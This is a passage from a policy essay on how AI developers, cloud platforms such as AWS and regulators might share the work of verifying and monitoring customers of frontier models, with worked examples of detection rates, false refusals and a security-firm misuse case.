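AWS holds the customer's login, payment history and, for some models, prompts. It can refuse the customer's next request without anyone else's approval. Heim and colleagues rated this kind of enforcement as highly feasible because cloud companies already suspend accounts for other reasons. If AWS verified customers, they could also pass one check to use every developer's models on the platform.

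*Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) makes a stronger claim about websites that distribute models, holding them mainly responsible for how easily people can get harmful ones. Its researchers searched two such sites, Civitai and Hugging Face, for terms associated with nonconsensual sexual images and found more than 29,000 models, though they didn't establish that every model was designed for that purpose. The argument is convincing for sites like these, because anyone can download a model and its developer then loses control of it. It is weaker for Claude, because Anthropic can still set conditions for each customer.

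The biggest objection is that customers can choose the most lenient platform. Suppose 100 barred companies want a model that two clouds sell. One cloud catches 80% of barred applicants, and the other 50%. If half the companies apply to each, the clouds catch 65 in total. If all of them know which cloud is more lenient and apply there, it catches only 50, and the stricter cloud's checks make no difference.

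This gets worse if companies refused by one cloud can apply to the other. Suppose the 50 companies that the lenient cloud refuses apply to the stricter one. If the two clouds' mistakes are unrelated, the stricter cloud wrongly approves 20% of them, or ten more companies. In total, 60 of the 100 get the model, compared with 50 if the lenient cloud were the only seller.

Cloud providers could share the names of companies they had refused, to stop those companies from getting access through another provider. Egan and Heim suggested a technique called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the names that appear on both their lists without revealing the rest. They also warned that sharing information between competitors could raise antitrust problems. US regulators had said that well-designed schemes for sharing information about cybersecurity threats probably wouldn't raise such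 problems, and Egan and Heim thought similar guidance could help.

AWS would be more likely than the developer to notice the dishonest client in the security firm case. If the competitor's server also ran on AWS, AWS could in principle see that the firm was testing another customer's system and ask for proof of permission. But it would have to compare one customer's prompts with another customer's account records, which many customers would dislike. If AWS dropped the firm, a cloud with a more lenient policy might accept it as a customer.

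### The platform checks to the developer's standard

Under this arrangement, the developer writes the requirements, the platform checks its customers, and an independent auditor reviews a sample of the customer files. For example, the auditor could review 400 files at AWS, find that 20 had no record of the customer's owner, and tell Anthropic that 5% of the files didn't meet the standard. Anthropic wouldn't need to see any customer's name, so AWS could keep its customer list private.

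A common standard could spare platforms from learning a new set of checks for each developer. IAPS proposes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lead work on minimum defences against distillation, including access controls and monitoring. IAPS expects smaller developers, cloud platforms and aggregators to benefit most, because they know less about such defences.

But developers don't agree on whom to exclude. *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (Atlantic Council, July 2026) cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Google allowed services in Singapore and Hong Kong if customers followed its usage policies. OpenAI allowed some Chinese-owned companies where it thought it could enforce its protections, though in June 2026 it had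 suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation. Anthropic's ownership rule would exclude all three subsidiaries if their Chinese parents held more than half of them.

AWS could handle these differences by recording the facts about each customer once and applying each developer's rule separately. A subsidiary in Singapore might then be able to use an OpenAI model but not Claude through the same AWS account. This is tedious but not difficult, because cloud platforms already control access model by model.

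A more basic weakness of audits is that they measure only whether the platform followed the standard. If the standard accepts a shareholder list, the file passes even when the listed shareholder is a nominee. A developer may also hesitate to act on a bad audit of a platform that brings in much of its revenue, as Deutsche Bank hesitated over Danske.

The security firm example shows how much depends on the standard's wording. If the standard requires a signed statement of ownership from each client, the auditor finds the recruitment company's statement and approves the client record. If it requires clients to prove they control the server by putting a particular file on it, the recruitment company can't do so and the test never starts. Anthropic uses the same kind of proof when it asks applicants to create a role in their AWS account. Requiring proof of control is better, and it would work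 whether the developer, the platform or the firm did the check.

### Both companies check

With two checks in a row, a barred company has to get past both. The stricter check misses 20 of the 100 barred companies. If the other check catches half of those, ten get through, so the two checks together catch 90%.

That result depends on the two checks making unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if both use the same documents. Suppose 15 of the 100 companies hide their real owner behind a nominee whom neither check can identify. If the stricter check still catches 80 of the 100, it misses only five of the other 85. The more lenient check, which catches 50, misses 35 of those 85. If these remaining mistakes are unrelated, about two of the 85 get past both checks. Including the 15 hidden ones, about 17 companies get through, so the two checks together catch about 83%. In the worst case, the lenient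 check catches no company that the stricter one missed, and the total stays at 80%.

Each check also turns away some honest customers. The table adds 10,000 honest applicants to the 100 barred ones and assumes that each check wrongly refuses 2% of the honest applicants. Every row also assumes that the checks make these errors independently of one another.

| Arrangement | Barred companies caught, out of 100 | Honest applicants refused, out of 10,000 |
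|---|---|---|
| Only the stricter check | 80 | 200 |
| Two routes, and everyone picks the lenient one | 50 | 200 |
| Two routes, and everyone refused tries the other | 40 | 4 |
| Both checks in turn, unrelated mistakes | 90 | 396 |
| Both checks in turn, 15 owners hidden from both | About 83 | 396 |

The second check catches ten more barred companies than the stricter check alone but refuses 196 more honest ones, or about 20 wrongful refusals for each extra barred company caught. If the 15 hidden owners are included, it catches only about three more barred companies, with more than 65 wrongful refusals for each. Most ordinary customers would be right to find this excessive. An appeal process could reinstate many of the honest companies, but someone would have to pay for the staff to run it.

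The trade-off is better for a restricted tier. If 200 companies apply and ten should be barred, adding the second check catches one more of those ten but wrongly refuses about four more legitimate applicants. Wrongly approving a company could also do far more harm, because the model is more dangerous. Two checks therefore make more sense for Mythos than for a model that summarises leases, although they can still delay a security team that needs the model during an attack.

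Checking a customer twice also costs more. A company that uses models from three developers through two clouds could face five checks, one by each developer and one by each cloud. A second check would not have caught the security firm's client, the recruitment company. The developer and the platform would both have correctly approved the firm, since it really is a security firm, and neither would have examined its client.

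### A regulator sets one duty

Legislators could require the same minimum check from every developer, platform and aggregator. In the earlier example, raising the lenient cloud from 50% to 80% would remove the reason to choose it. The Atlantic Council article calls for extending beneficial-ownership disclosure through the whole chain of AI resellers and business customers. It also suggests tracking the officers and owners of restricted companies, because people in the spyware industry often reappear under a new company name.

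Someone would have to enforce the rule. According to Egan and Heim, US regulators didn't enforce banks' reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but customers also tried harder to avoid being reported. For rented computing power, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that regulators inspect cloud companies' customer records, usage logs and system settings.

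Verifying customers could be expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. AI companies have far fewer customers than banks do, but if every $5 account needed a full ownership check, many of those accounts would disappear. A rule could exempt small customers, but it would probably also exempt the extortion group's three accounts, and a relay could spread its traffic over thousands of small accounts. Egan and Heim describe how bank customers used a similar tactic, splitting up payments to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit.

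Privacy law may limit what a government can require. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) argues that the US government could probably make cloud companies report objective figures, such as how much computing power a customer used. Forcing them to open encrypted customer data is more likely to breach the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. A cloud company may count as the government's agent if it searches data only because the government told it to, but may not if it does so for its own reasons. Lu was writing about rented computing power, and courts might treat prompts differently because AWS has to process them to answer. Still, a duty to verify owners seems legally safer than a duty to read prompts and report suspicious ones.

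False reports are another problem. Heim and colleagues found classifiers that could identify types of AI work on rented computers with 95% accuracy, but warned that a 5% error rate might be too high for reports to a regulator. A duty to report every suspicious prompt could produce many more false alarms, because a network engineer and an attacker may ask the same question.

Letting governments choose the customers also raises a political objection. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), argues that decisions about who may use frontier models are quietly moving out of open politics. The US government has so far avoided a general licensing system. An executive order of June 2026 let developers work with the government to choose early users of certain models, but its section on early access didn't authorise mandatory licensing,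 as okhodjaev explains in *The Access List*. A legal duty to verify customers wouldn't have to give officials a say over individual customers, but it would create records that officials could later demand.

Foreign sellers can also undercut a national rule. The Atlantic Council article gives the example of QuaDream, an Israeli spyware company that set up a subsidiary abroad to reach European customers after Israel restricted its exports. A US rule would bind Anthropic wherever it sold Claude, but would be harder to enforce against a relay in another country.

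Ownership disclosure wouldn't have helped in the security firm's case, because the recruitment company lied about the server, not its owners. A regulator could instead require the security firm to confirm that each client controls the system it wants tested, and fine the firm for failing to do so. This puts the duty on the company that deals with the client, much as US rules make drug distributors responsible for knowing the pharmacies they supply.

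### Giving each duty to a different company

Most objections are to giving one company every duty. The platform is the natural choice to establish identity and ownership because it already has an account and a contract with the customer. It could collect this information once, to a common standard, and let each developer apply its own rules. For customers of ordinary models, the platform could start with a company registration number and check ownership only if spending passed a limit or something seemed wrong. This would miss some small barred customers, but it would keep $5 accounts affordable.

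The developer should decide who qualifies for a restricted tier, since it knows the model and can apply the same standard however customers get access. It should ask about purpose as part of that decision, because asking every ordinary customer adds little if nobody checks the answers.

The company that runs the model is best placed to monitor it, but the developer could supply the detection software and update it after seeing a new kind of attack. On Bedrock, AWS could tell Anthropic which account had triggered an alert, how serious the alert was and what kind of misuse it suggested, without sending the prompt. Anthropic would learn the names of a few suspicious customers instead of the whole customer list. OpenAI designed its Private Safety Processing to share the same limited information about alerts.

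Contracts should set a deadline for suspending a customer as well as name who is responsible for it. A contract could require AWS to cut off a customer within, say, an hour of the developer withdrawing its access to a restricted model, and let AWS act without waiting for the developer in an emergency. The customer would need a quick way to appeal, especially if its own clients depended on the service.

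In the security firm's case, this arrangement would connect records that AWS and the firm hold separately. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) points out that calls to a hosted model leave a record against an account, even when someone else controls the software making them. After the break-in, an investigator could use AWS's records to identify the firm, and the firm's records to identify the recruitment company. This works only if both AWS and the firm have kept their records, so the developer could make record-keeping a condition of the tier.

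Developers and platforms could put most of this in their contracts now, as card networks did. It is harder to get a platform to pay for ownership checks that mainly protect the developer. A developer could offer a larger share of the revenue to platforms that pass an audit, or charge a platform for each barred customer the audit finds. Aggregators and small clouds would need a cheaper option, such as buying the checks from a larger platform. Otherwise, they might stop selling the models that require the checks.
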